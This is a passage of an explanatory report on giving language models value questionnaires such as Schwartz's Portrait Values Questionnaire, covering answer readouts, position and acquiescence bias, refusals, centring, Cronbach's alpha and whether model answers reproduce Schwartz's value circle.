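# Surveying language models about their values: rating scales, forced choices, position bias and what the answers show

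## What does it mean to give a language model a survey?

Surveying a language model about its values means giving it a questionnaire or a set of written dilemmas, recording the answers, and scoring them much as a psychologist would score a person's. The result is a value profile, which gives each value a score for its priority relative to the others in the model's answers. The practice dates from about 2022, but most of the instruments are older because researchers took them from studies of people: personality inventories, opinion polls, and the value questionnaires of Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

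Researchers survey language models in the hope of predicting how they will behave. People use these models for emotional support and ethical advice, and children talk to chatbots that run on them, so it would be useful to know beforehand which way a given model leans. Questionnaires can help researchers make this kind of prediction about people. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ask whether the same is true for models and conclude, as their title states, that *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*.

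A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that after "Can you come" the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, while changing "come" to "eat" reverses the two. To write, the program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random they are. At 0 the program always takes the most probable token, and higher settings make less probable tokens more likely to be drawn.

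Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions. Developers then train the model further, on example replies and people's judgements of replies, so that it answers as an assistant would. This further training also changes the model's survey answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained this way, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Most people in some groups of Americans also approved of him, but the model's answers showed almost none of the disagreement within those groups.

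### Two kinds of question

Most value questionnaires consist of Likert items, statements that the respondent answers on an ordered scale. In *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) gave such items to GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020. They told the model that it would read descriptions of some people and asked it to rate how much each person "is or is not like you", from 1 (very much like me) to 6 (not like me at all). One description began "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to them". The word "Response:" followed the description, and GPT-3 completed the line with a 3, "somewhat like me". Low numbers mean strong agreement on this scale, so they reversed it before scoring, which turned the 3 into a 4. Other studies number the scale in the opposite direction from the start, with 6 for "very much like me".

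A forced-choice item allows only one of the offered options, usually two, and has no neutral answer. One example is the question about a person's sex in the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau questionnaire, where A is male and B is female. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models questions from this survey, ended each prompt with "Answer:", and recorded the probability each model assigned to each letter. The answers of GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, implied a population with too many men when male was listed first and far too many women when female was listed first.

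A forced-choice item on values makes the respondent choose between two of them. A researcher might take two people from Schwartz's questionnaires, one for whom it is important "to have a good time" and one for whom it is important "never to annoy anyone", and require the model to pick the one it resembles more. On a Likert scale, the model could give both a 6. The forced choice shows which value ranked higher, but not by how much or whether either mattered at all.

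### Schwartz's ten values and the portraits

Those two people stand for hedonism and conformity, two of the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. He derives them from three requirements of human existence: meeting bodily needs, coordinating with other people, and helping groups survive and do well. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, since people who live together have to hold back impulses that would hurt others.

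| Value | What it aims at | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action; creating and exploring | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success through competence that others recognise | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
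| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

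The theory arranges these values in a circle. The rows follow its order, so universalism in the bottom row is next to self-direction in the top row on the circle. Neighbouring values are compatible. Achievement is beside power, for example, because someone who seeks personal success will often gain authority over others. Values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement is opposite benevolence because pursuing personal success is likely to get in the way of helping people, and stimulation is opposite tradition because a taste for novelty undermines old customs.

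The circle makes the theory testable, because if an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should decrease in both directions around the circle. Schwartz illustrates this with the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 people said whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated negatively with conformity and tradition and positively with universalism and hedonism. He reports evidence for the circular structure in samples from 67 nations. A later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

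The usual instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each item is a one- or two-sentence portrait of a person and what matters to them, and the respondent rates how similar that person is to themselves. The items don't need to use the word "value". *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares three versions. The PVQ-21 has 21 items and takes most people two to five minutes. GPT-3 answered this version under its other name, the Human Values Scale. The PVQ-40 has 40 items, and the PVQ-RR has 57 and can also score the 19 narrower values.

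Shorter versions of the questionnaire measure values less reliably. Psychologists use a coefficient called alpha, which has a maximum of 1, to measure how closely the answers to items on the same value go together. Across the ten values, it averages 0.57 on the shortest version, 0.64 on the middle one and 0.77 on the longest. A PVQ-21 score for a single value rests on two or three answers, so it is a rough measure even in people.

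### Three reasons to survey a model

Researchers put surveys to models for different purposes, and the same sheet of answers means something different under each.

One purpose is to simulate human respondents. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 thousands of short backstories based on the demographic data of real participants in American surveys, then checked whether its answers matched the participants' own. They call the result a "silicon sample". In this work, any leaning of the model's own is a nuisance. GPT-3's internet training text does not represent the American electorate, so the researchers drew their backstories from a nationally representative survey to get the right mix of simulated people.

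Surveys are also used to compare models with human populations. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center polls, and measured how close the answers of nine models came to those of the American public and of 60 groups within it. On most topics, the gap between model and public was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) made the same kind of comparison across countries with a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA, and found that a model's default answers were closer to those of some populations than others. This kind of comparison does not require the model to have opinions. Santurkar and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not think it has any, and that its answers reflect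 the people who took part in making it.

The rest of this report is about the remaining purpose, profiling the model itself. In an early attempt, Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3 the Human Values Scale and a personality inventory without assigning it an identity. They collected 100 responses to each item at every temperature they tested above zero and averaged them into scores. A model's "own" answers here are those it gives when the prompt does not tell it to be someone else, and the term doesn't imply that the model has a self.

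### What a questionnaire assumes about whoever fills it in

Suppose a man wants to know how fit his friends are, so he weighs them. Fitness is the construct, the property he wants to measure. His bathroom scale shows the same figures on Monday and Tuesday, so the measurement is reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when repeated. But it is not valid, because validity means measuring what one claims to measure, and weight is not fitness. Similarly, if a model gives the same answer in all of a hundred runs, that is evidence that the answer is reliable, but it doesn't show what the answer measures.

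Psychologists have spent decades gathering evidence on both counts for the PVQ, but all of it concerns people. The central difficulty in surveying a model is that it can violate a questionnaire's assumptions about the respondent and still return a complete, tidy set of numbers.

Some of the assumptions are explicit. Schwartz writes that the portraits work because people can recognise their own values when they compare themselves with somebody else, even if they have never put those values into words. A person can compare the portrait with their own life, but it is much less clear what a language model would compare it with. Some of the values also seem to fit a model badly, since hedonism is about bodily pleasure and the whole theory starts from the needs of organisms. Even the answer scale reflects human habits, with more points on the "like me" side because people in pretests used that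 side more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a similar complaint about the census questions, which are carefully worded to prevent human errors but not to counter a model's preference for the letter A.

Questionnaires also assume one respondent who remembers the earlier questions. Miotto and colleagues at first sent GPT-3 each item separately, and it scored high on nearly everything, with averages from 4.5 for conformity to just under 6 for benevolence. As they remark, it is hard to imagine a person who values tradition and conformity as well as novelty and independence. They then repeated the survey with all earlier items and answers in the prompt. Conformity fell to 2.2, and security fell from 5.9 to 2.7, dropping from third to ninth among the ten values. Self-direction, universalism and benevolence stayed above 5.

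The new profile looks far more like a person's, and Miotto and colleagues treat it as the better one. They may be right, but the earlier answers also give the model a pattern to continue, which could explain some of the added coherence. GPT-3 is long out of date, and we shouldn't expect a current model to produce the same numbers. Every later study has had to choose between asking each item separately and showing the model its earlier answers.

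Even when a model answers the whole questionnaire in one session, its scores may not relate to each other as people's do. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave all 57 items of the PVQ-RR together to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, 300 times for each kind of prompt. With plain instructions, the scores did not correlate as Schwartz's circle describes and as human data show. They came much closer when the prompt added a character to play, such as a person devoted to "obeying all rules and laws". In people, a high score for security helps predict the scores for tradition and stimulation. Without those relationships, a model's default "security" score may not mean what it means in Schwartz's theory.

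A survey also assumes that the respondent has not studied the test. Miotto and colleagues warned that GPT-3's training text quite possibly included both questionnaires, along with the literature on what a normal result looks like. Unpublished items would avoid this, they noted, but nobody has validated them. Song and colleagues have since shown that a model can give socially desirable answers without having memorised the test. They gave the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 to eight open models and found that an item's wording usually reveals which value it measures, so a model can match its answer to the topic. When they rewrote the items to make the target less obvious, answers to items on the same value were less consistent. At least part of the consistency that looks like a stable trait therefore comes from how obvious the questions are, and it disappears when the researchers examine the replies that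 the same models are likely to give to users.

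## How is an answer read out of the model?

A language model produces only token probabilities and text, so researchers need a rule, called a readout, for turning one or the other into a recorded answer. Four readouts are in common use, and they can give different answers for the same model and question.

### From token probabilities to a rating

Suppose an item describes a person who cares a great deal about safety, and the model has to rate how similar it is to that person from 1 (not like me) to 5 (very much like me). The quickest method is to look up the probability the model assigns to each option, here the tokens "1" to "5", without having it write anything. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with the census questions. Anyone can get these probabilities from an open model (one that its developer has published for others to run), but many companies withhold them for their own models.

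The five probabilities rarely add up to 1, because the model also gives some probability to other openings, such as "I" or "Sure". The researcher therefore renormalises them, which means dividing each one by their total. Multiplying each rating by its renormalised probability and adding up the results gives the expected rating. If $q_k$ is the raw probability of rating $k$, then

$$p_k = \frac{q_k}{q_1+q_2+q_3+q_4+q_5}, \qquad \text{expected rating} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p_k$$

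| Rating | Raw probability | Renormalised | Rating × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .03 | .05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | .06 | .10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | .12 | .20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | .24 | .40 | 1.60 |
| 5 | .15 | .25 | 1.25 |
| Total | .60 | 1.00 | 3.70 |

The expected rating is 3.70, but a researcher who keeps only the most likely answer records a 4. Suppose an item on another value has probabilities of .01, .02, .07, .50 and .40. Its expected rating is 4.26 and its most likely answer is also 4, so the two values tie even though their expected ratings differ by more than half a point. Keeping only the most likely answer can also exaggerate a small difference. If ratings 4 and 5 have probabilities of .33 and .32, a tiny change in the prompt can swap them, which changes the recorded answer by a whole point but the expected rating by only 0.01.

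The best evidence for using the probability-weighted average comes from models that grade other models' replies, where researchers can check the grades against human preferences. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average was more accurate than the most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. One reason was that using the most likely grade produced many ties, with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, rating 35% of the pairs as equal. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that the scores models state outright bunch around arbitrary numbers and that the weighted average measures better. The gain shrinks in larger models. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) points out that these can put so much probability on one number that the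 average is almost the same as that number.

Renormalising also hides how likely the model was to begin its reply with a number. If the raw probabilities in the table were a hundred times smaller, the expected rating would still be 3.70. The researcher also has to look up the right tokens, because "A" and "A" with a space before it are different tokens, and some models put most of their probability on the version with the space. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, found that switching between the two could change the answer to more than half of the questions. The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the tokens that express the same answer, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does for yes and no. If a label takes up several tokens, as "x1" might, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, multiply the probabilities of its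 parts.

### Letters, full answers and free text

Another option is to let the model write its reply and have a small program, a parser, find the letter or number in it. This works with any model that returns text, but it adds sampling noise. In the example above, draws would scatter around 3.70 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so an average of ten draws would typically be off by about 0.35 and an average of a hundred by about 0.11. Less likely answers can also be missed entirely. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 1, that chance would be 59%.

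Parsers also fail when a model words its answer in a way the programmer did not foresee. Researchers can prevent this by restricting the model's vocabulary to the valid options. But then a model that would have declined to answer has to pick an option, and researchers cannot tell from the data that it would have declined.

The likelihood readout scores whole answers, such as "A. Strongly agree", instead of single letters. The researcher supplies each possible answer in turn and reads off how probable the model finds each of its tokens. Simply multiplying these would penalise long answers, since every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. Shen and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean. For an answer $i$ of $n_i$ tokens with probabilities $p_{i,t}$,

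$$s_i = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n_i} p_{i,t}\Big)^{1/n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The inverse of $s_i$ is the answer's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. This readout suits base models, which may not follow an instruction to reply with a letter. However, it requires probabilities for text that the researcher wrote, which in practice means using an open model. It can also give a high score to an answer that the model would never write unprompted.

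Taking the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities can also make a strong preference look mild. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of .90 and B .10, and each letter starts a four-token answer whose other three tokens are practically certain because the model can copy them from the prompt. The geometric means are then about .97 and .56, the fourth roots of .90 and .10, which renormalise to .63 and .37.

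Finally, the researcher can accept free text and have a judge, usually another language model, decide which option it matches. This also requires only the model's text output, but the result depends on the judge's accuracy. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested several judges on replies to opinion questions. String matching classified 55% of the replies correctly, and a small open model given no examples classified 35% correctly. The same model reached 96% after training on 80 hand-labelled replies and 99% after training on 1,000.

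### When the first token and the written answer disagree

In early 2024, researchers usually read a model's answer to a multiple-choice question by taking the option letter with the highest first-token probability. Wang, Ma and colleagues checked whether that letter matched the answer in the model's written reply. They gave six open models 414 questions from OpinionQA, asking each question ten times with the options in a different order. The two answers disagreed 66.2% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time in the 70-billion-parameter version.

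Refusals caused much, but not all, of the disagreement. One prompt included a sample question with the line "Answer: C" to demonstrate the format. With that prompt, the first-token readout gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which the first token can mislead. A reply may begin "I believe the answer is A", so that the first token is not an option label. Or it may begin "A possible answer could be C", where the first token matches a label but is only the English article. The researchers instead write the start of the reply for the model, for example "The correct option is:", and read the probabilities after that. On tests of knowledge and reasoning,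 this raised the average accuracy of eight models by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points.

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of reading out an answer. They had ten open models simulate real people's answers to political surveys, 32 million times in all. They tested the stability of each method by changing the order of the options and whether they were lettered, then measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In the largest models, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, and adding a fixed opening to the reply raised this only to 0.32. Restricting the model to valid options in a written reply gave 0.74, and classifying free text gave 0.76. The researchers advise against using token probabilities, but leave open whether the result applies to questions about the model itself.

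Despite these findings, Schwager and colleagues still call option-token probabilities the standard readout in 2026. They use this readout themselves, while acknowledging that it can diverge from the model's written answers.

### Three readouts on the same value questions

Shen and colleagues compared option tokens, full-answer likelihood and generated text on questions about values, without asking the models to imitate a human respondent. They took 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion, family and politics, and gave them to ten models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and to base versions of some of them. For generated text, they sampled ten replies to each question at a temperature of 1.

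The researchers asked each question in three styles: plain, with the reply already started ("Certainly! I would select option"), and after a sample question about which animal lives in the water. They also reversed the options and swapped the letters for other labels. None of these changes alters a question's meaning, so the answer should not change. They measured how often the most probable answer changed (the mismatch rate) and how far the whole probability distribution moved. If the top answer's probability falls from .90 to .60, it is still the most probable answer, so the shift shows up only in the second measure.

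Full-answer likelihood was the steadiest readout overall. When the prompt style changed, its distributions moved less than those of the other readouts in every model. Some of this may be due to the formula, because the geometric mean flattens the distributions, which brings them closer together. But flattening can't explain the lower mismatch rates of full-answer likelihood in the Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral model families.

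Shen and colleagues found that written answers were not consistently steadier than option tokens across prompt styles. Written answers had an advantage only when the order or labels of the options changed, and only in the Llama and Qwen families. By contrast, an earlier study of exam questions, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found written answers more robust than first tokens in the models where the two often disagreed.

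Model size made a large difference. The table gives mismatch rates for option tokens across prompt styles, before and after a correction that estimates and removes a model's preference for each label regardless of its content.

| Model | Mismatch before correction | Mismatch after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.6% | 11.7% |

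Of the 13 models on which they tried the correction, ten still had a mismatch rate above 20%.

Shen and colleagues point out that a rule which always gives every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but provide no information about the model. They therefore added two tests of whether the answers are informative. In one, they told the models to answer as someone from a given country, and the answers nearly always moved closer to that country's real survey results. In several models, including Llama-3.1-70B, answers read from generated text moved less than those from the other readouts.

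The other test asked the models to rate actions in short scenarios. In one, a person's spouse suggests taking in their elderly parents, and the person either prepares a room or proposes a care home nearby. A model whose survey answers put great weight on family should rate preparing the room higher. The correlation between survey answers and action ratings was only 0.2 to 0.4 in most cases, and in some of the weaker models it was absent or negative. No method of reading out the answers was consistently best.

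### Refusals, hedges and missing answers

Models don't always choose one of the options offered. The smallest Llama 2 model in Wang, Ma and colleagues' study refused up to 51.4% of the opinion questions, and most of the models refused more often when the format instructions were loose. Models also sometimes hedge ("it depends on the situation") or answer in a form that the parser misses. How the researcher handles these replies can change how values rank in a model's profile.

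Suppose a model responds to an item about security ten times, giving six 5s and four refusals. Dropping the refusals gives an average of 5.0. Shen and colleagues instead split each reply without a valid option equally among all the options. On a scale from 1 to 5, this amounts to scoring the reply as a neutral 3, which lowers the average to 4.2. If benevolence consistently scores 4.5, security ranks above it under the first rule and below it under the second. For a value the model rejects, with six 1s and four refusals, the second rule raises the average from 1.0 to 1.8. Neutral scoring therefore makes a model look more indifferent on topics where its developer trained it to decline.

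Dropping refusals has a different problem, because it assumes the missing answers would have resembled the others. If a model refuses every item about religion but answers those about family customs, its "tradition" score reflects only customs. The token-probability readout drops refusals automatically, because renormalising discards all the probability on the opening words of a refusal.

It seems safer to report these replies as separate categories, with their rates for each value next to the scores. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained their classifier to recognise refusals, "I don't know" and "no correct answer" as well as the listed options. Parse failures need their own category because they are faults in the researcher's program, and a better parser can recover the answer. Hedged answers are the hardest to classify. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of language models as judges, reports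 that these judges choose labels like "conflicting" less often than their instructions allow, so a judge may well turn "it depends" into a yes or a no.

### Reasoning and hidden probabilities

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning usually settles the answer. *Cherry-pick Override* describes a failed attempt to tell from the probability of the final label whether a judge had considered the alternatives. It failed because the label copied the conclusion the judge had already written. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured a similar effect in GPT-4o. When it explained itself before grading a reply, the standard deviation of its grades fell from .103 to .039 on a scale from 0 to 1.

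An expected rating that a researcher computes after the reasoning will therefore tend to be close to a whole number. That looks like conviction, but it describes only one line of reasoning, and another run may reason its way to a different answer. With $r$ for a possible chain of reasoning, the full probability of an answer is

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{answer} \mid r)$$

When a model reasons before answering, there are too many possible chains of reasoning to add up their probabilities, so the researcher has to sample complete replies, including the reasoning, and count the answers. In Ahnert and colleagues' simulations, reasoning did not consistently bring the answers closer to those of real people, and reading answers from token probabilities produced more invalid answers in reasoning models.

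The provider often determines which readout a survey can use. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, OpenAI returned probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, while Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and the reasoning models tested offered none. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series stating that reasoning models do not support token probabilities, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, developers can switch reasoning off only at effort settings up to "high", and the reasoning they can read is a summary.

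When a commercial model doesn't expose its answer probabilities, researchers can only sample answer letters or have free-text answers judged. To find out whether the model gives a rating of 4 with probability .40 or .99, they have to ask the same question many times and count how often it answers 4.

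## How are ratings turned into a value profile?

The most direct way to build a value profile is to collect dense ratings, where the model rates every item separately without comparing it with others. The researcher sends each item in a fresh prompt, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and then asks for every rating again with the scale reversed. The researcher then averages the ratings of items that belong to the same value and subtracts the model's overall average.

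### Reversing, averaging and centring

Reversing the scale in a second round and averaging the results cancels a preference for particular numbers. Suppose 6 means "very much like me" in the first round and "not like me at all" in the second, so the researcher converts each second-round answer $x$ to $7-x$. A model that would otherwise rate a portrait 5, but whose answers run half a point too high, gives 5.5 in the first round. In the second round it gives 2.5 instead of 2, which converts to 4.5. The average of the two rounds is 5. The precaution seems worthwhile, since *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models answered fairly consistently when items changed slightly in wording, but much less so when the response options changed order.

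Reversal does not help with a model that tends to answer "like me" whichever number stands for it. Such a model's ratings are too high in both rounds, and so is their average. Centring removes this kind of excess. If $\bar{x}_v$ is the average rating of the items for value $v$, and there are $V$ values with equally many items, the centred score is

$$c_v = \bar{x}_v - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{u=1}^{V}\bar{x}_u$$

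Rozen and colleagues score the PVQ-RR in this way, averaging three items for each value, and say that centring is the recommended practice in values research. The table shows how centring affects the scores of two invented models.

| Value | Model A | Model B | A centred | B centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |
| Universalism | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
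| Power | 3 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The raw ratings differ on every value, but the centred profiles are identical. Psychologists centre people's scores because some people choose high numbers for nearly everything, which reflects how they use the scale more than what they care about.

Centring also erases real differences in strength. If model A endorses all four values more strongly than model B, the centred profiles don't show it. A model that rates everything 6 and one that rates everything 1 both get a row of zeros. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning that they show how one respondent's values compare with each other, but not how strongly the respondent holds any of them.

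Centred scores also depend on each other, because they always add up to zero. Suppose a new version of model A rates power 5 instead of 3 and gives the other values the same ratings as before. Its average rises to 5.5, so its centred score for benevolence falls from +1 to +0.5. With 19 values instead of four, the same change would lower the other scores by only about 0.1.

### Number of questions, ties and scale length

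Ratings need far fewer questions than forced choices. With one item per value, 16 values require 16 ratings, or 32 if the researcher runs the scale in both directions. The same values form 120 pairs, and asking about each pair in both orders takes 240 forced choices. Sampling every question 100 times produces 3,200 answers for the two-direction ratings and 24,000 for the forced choices. The gap widens as the list grows, since $n$ values need $2n$ ratings but $n(n-1)$ forced choices.

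However, a rating task lets the model give different values the same rating. Benevolence and universalism tie in the example above, and with 16 values and only six possible answers, a single round of whole-number ratings must contain ties. Averaging over several items or samples breaks many of these ties, as does using the probability-weighted rating.

Scores that cluster at the top of the scale are harder to correct. Most portraits describe something many people admire, so a model can give nearly all of them high ratings, as GPT-3 did when it answered each item separately. A tendency to give socially desirable answers adds to this clustering, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) found that tendency stronger on Likert items than in choices between equally desirable statements. Suppose a third model has the same priorities as model B but rates everything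 two points higher. It would need to give 7, 7, 6 and 4, but the scale stops at 6, so it gives 6, 6, 6 and 4. Self-direction now ties with benevolence and universalism, and neither centring nor any later calculation can recover the difference.

There is only weak evidence that using a longer scale, such as 0 to 100, helps. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with decimals allowed on all three, and found that models' grades agreed best with people's on the 0–5 scale. Models' stated scores also tend to bunch around arbitrary numbers, so a scale with 101 points may yield far fewer than 101 distinct answers. Where token probabilities are available, using them to compute a weighted average of the ratings on a short scale looks like a better way to get finer scores.

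Changing the scale can also change the result. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models rate the political leaning, sentiment or toxicity of 11,700 texts. They used 16 scales, which differed in the number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they accepted decimals, and whether they included negative numbers. They converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and compared pairs of scales that differed in one feature. Changing that feature moved a text's score by 0.10 on average, equivalent to half a point on a scale from 1 to 6, and moved about 20% of the texts from one third of the range to another. Detailed scoring instructions did not reduce these shifts, but more reasoning did in the open models.

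Toxicity ratings changed the most, especially between scales with and without negative numbers. Toxicity was the only quality tested that runs from absent to strong instead of between two opposites. People read a 0 at the bottom of a scale as the absence of a quality and a −5 as the opposite quality, and models may do something similar. Ratings from "not like me at all" to "very much like me" arguably also run from absent to strong, so negative numbers seem risky in a value questionnaire.

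It is less clear how much these shifts would affect a value profile. If a new scale raises all of a model's ratings equally, centring removes the change, but we can't tell from an average shift of 0.10 whether the ratings moved together. The models were also scoring other people's texts, not describing themselves. Jo and colleagues recommend repeating a measurement on a second scale, which would be an easy check for a value profile too.

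### What Cronbach's alpha measures

A value's score averages several items, and that average makes sense only if the items belong together. Alpha, or Cronbach's alpha in full, is the usual measure of this internal consistency. In its standardised form, it depends on the number of items $k$ and the average correlation between them, $\bar{r}$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

With three items, an average correlation of .50 gives an alpha of .75, and an average correlation of .25 gives an alpha of .50. In a human sample, the correlations come from differences between people, because those who resemble one portrait of security tend to resemble the others. A single model is one respondent, so researchers have to find another source of variation, and the source they choose determines what alpha means.

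One option is to treat repeated runs of the same model as different respondents. Hyland, Newsham and Prince do this in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, using a protocol for giving the PVQ-RR to models. They tested it mainly on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, at a temperature of 1. Their prompt asked how well each statement reflected the personality the model's creators wanted it to have, rather than how similar each portrait was to the model. They presented the items in five ways, with 300 runs of each, and followed Schwartz in accepting an alpha of at least .60.

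| How the model received the items | Value scales with acceptable alpha (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Each item in a separate prompt | 0 |
| All items in one prompt, standard order | 16 |
| All items in one prompt, shuffled | 13 |
| One after another in a conversation, standard order | 15 |
| One after another in a conversation, shuffled | 15 |

Hyland and colleagues conclude that a model needs some surrounding context to answer coherently, and they put all the items in one prompt for the rest of their study. But the zero in the first row does not support that conclusion. When items are in separate prompts, the random variation in their answers is independent from run to run, so the correlation between two items will be close to zero however sensible the answers are. A researcher who asks each item separately therefore can't use this version of alpha.

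Alpha is also uninformative when answers hardly vary. With all items in one prompt, the scale for universalism-concern, which covers equality and justice, had an alpha of −.01. Its standard deviation over 300 runs was only 0.07, so there was almost no variation for the items to share.

The order of the values is more informative here than alpha. In all five formats, two kinds of universalism and two kinds of benevolence took the top four places, and the two kinds of power came last. The order of the other values depended heavily on the format. For example, societal security ranked 15th of 19 when the model received each item separately, but tied for fifth when it received them one after another in a conversation.

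In their protocol, Hyland and colleagues also recommend running the questionnaire 300 times. They based this number on a test of 700 runs in which they tracked the averages of four values. The averages settled after 150 to 200 runs, and by about 300 their standard errors (the typical sampling error of an average) were below 0.03. However, more runs reduce only the random variation under one prompt. When the researchers replaced neutral pronouns in the portraits with feminine ones, 8 of the 19 value scores changed significantly, and extra runs would not remove that difference.

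### How consistency can mislead

High consistency may only mean that a model recognises which items are related, as Song and colleagues' tests with reworded questionnaires suggested. They also measured how much of the variation between the original items' scores depends on which value each item belongs to. This statistic can be calculated even when runs do not differ. On the PVQ-40 it averaged 53%, far above the level expected from assigning items to values at random.

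A model's answers can be consistent even when the content of the questions has no effect on them. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking, treating each model as one respondent. Some of the scales include reversed items. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the neuroticism score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. A model that agrees with everything contradicts itself on such a scale, but looks perfectly consistent on a scale without reversed items.

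Reversed items make it possible to separate the trait from the bias. Let $\bar{R}_f$ be a model's average answer to the ordinary items, $\bar{R}_r$ its average answer to the reversed ones, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. The estimates of the trait $\theta$ and the bias $b$ are then

$$\hat{\theta} = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r), \qquad \hat{b} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r) - m$$

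A model that answers 4 to every item on a scale from 1 to 5 gets a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item of the personality inventory.

On scales with few or no reversed items, alpha across the models was .85 to .96, which psychologists normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced scales, it fell to around zero or below. In the personality inventory, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people.

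The PVQ has no reversed items, since answering "like me" always raises the score for the value being measured. A high alpha on its raw ratings could therefore also come from bias. Centring removes the bias $b$ if it is the same for every value. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is most stable within a single inventory, which makes this assumption more plausible, although they did not test value questionnaires. They also tried reversing the response scale for every item, but alpha still depended on the share of reversed items. They suggest reversing the scale for only half the items, which nobody has tested yet.

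### Do the answers form Schwartz's circle?

Schwartz's circle allows a more demanding test than alpha. Rozen and colleagues calculated the correlations between the 19 values across the runs of each prompt and used them to draw a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. They then aligned this map as closely as possible with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. The sum of the squared distances between matching values measures how far the model's structure is from the human one, where 0 is a perfect match.

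| What the prompt added to the instructions | Distance from the human map, over six models and two temperatures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
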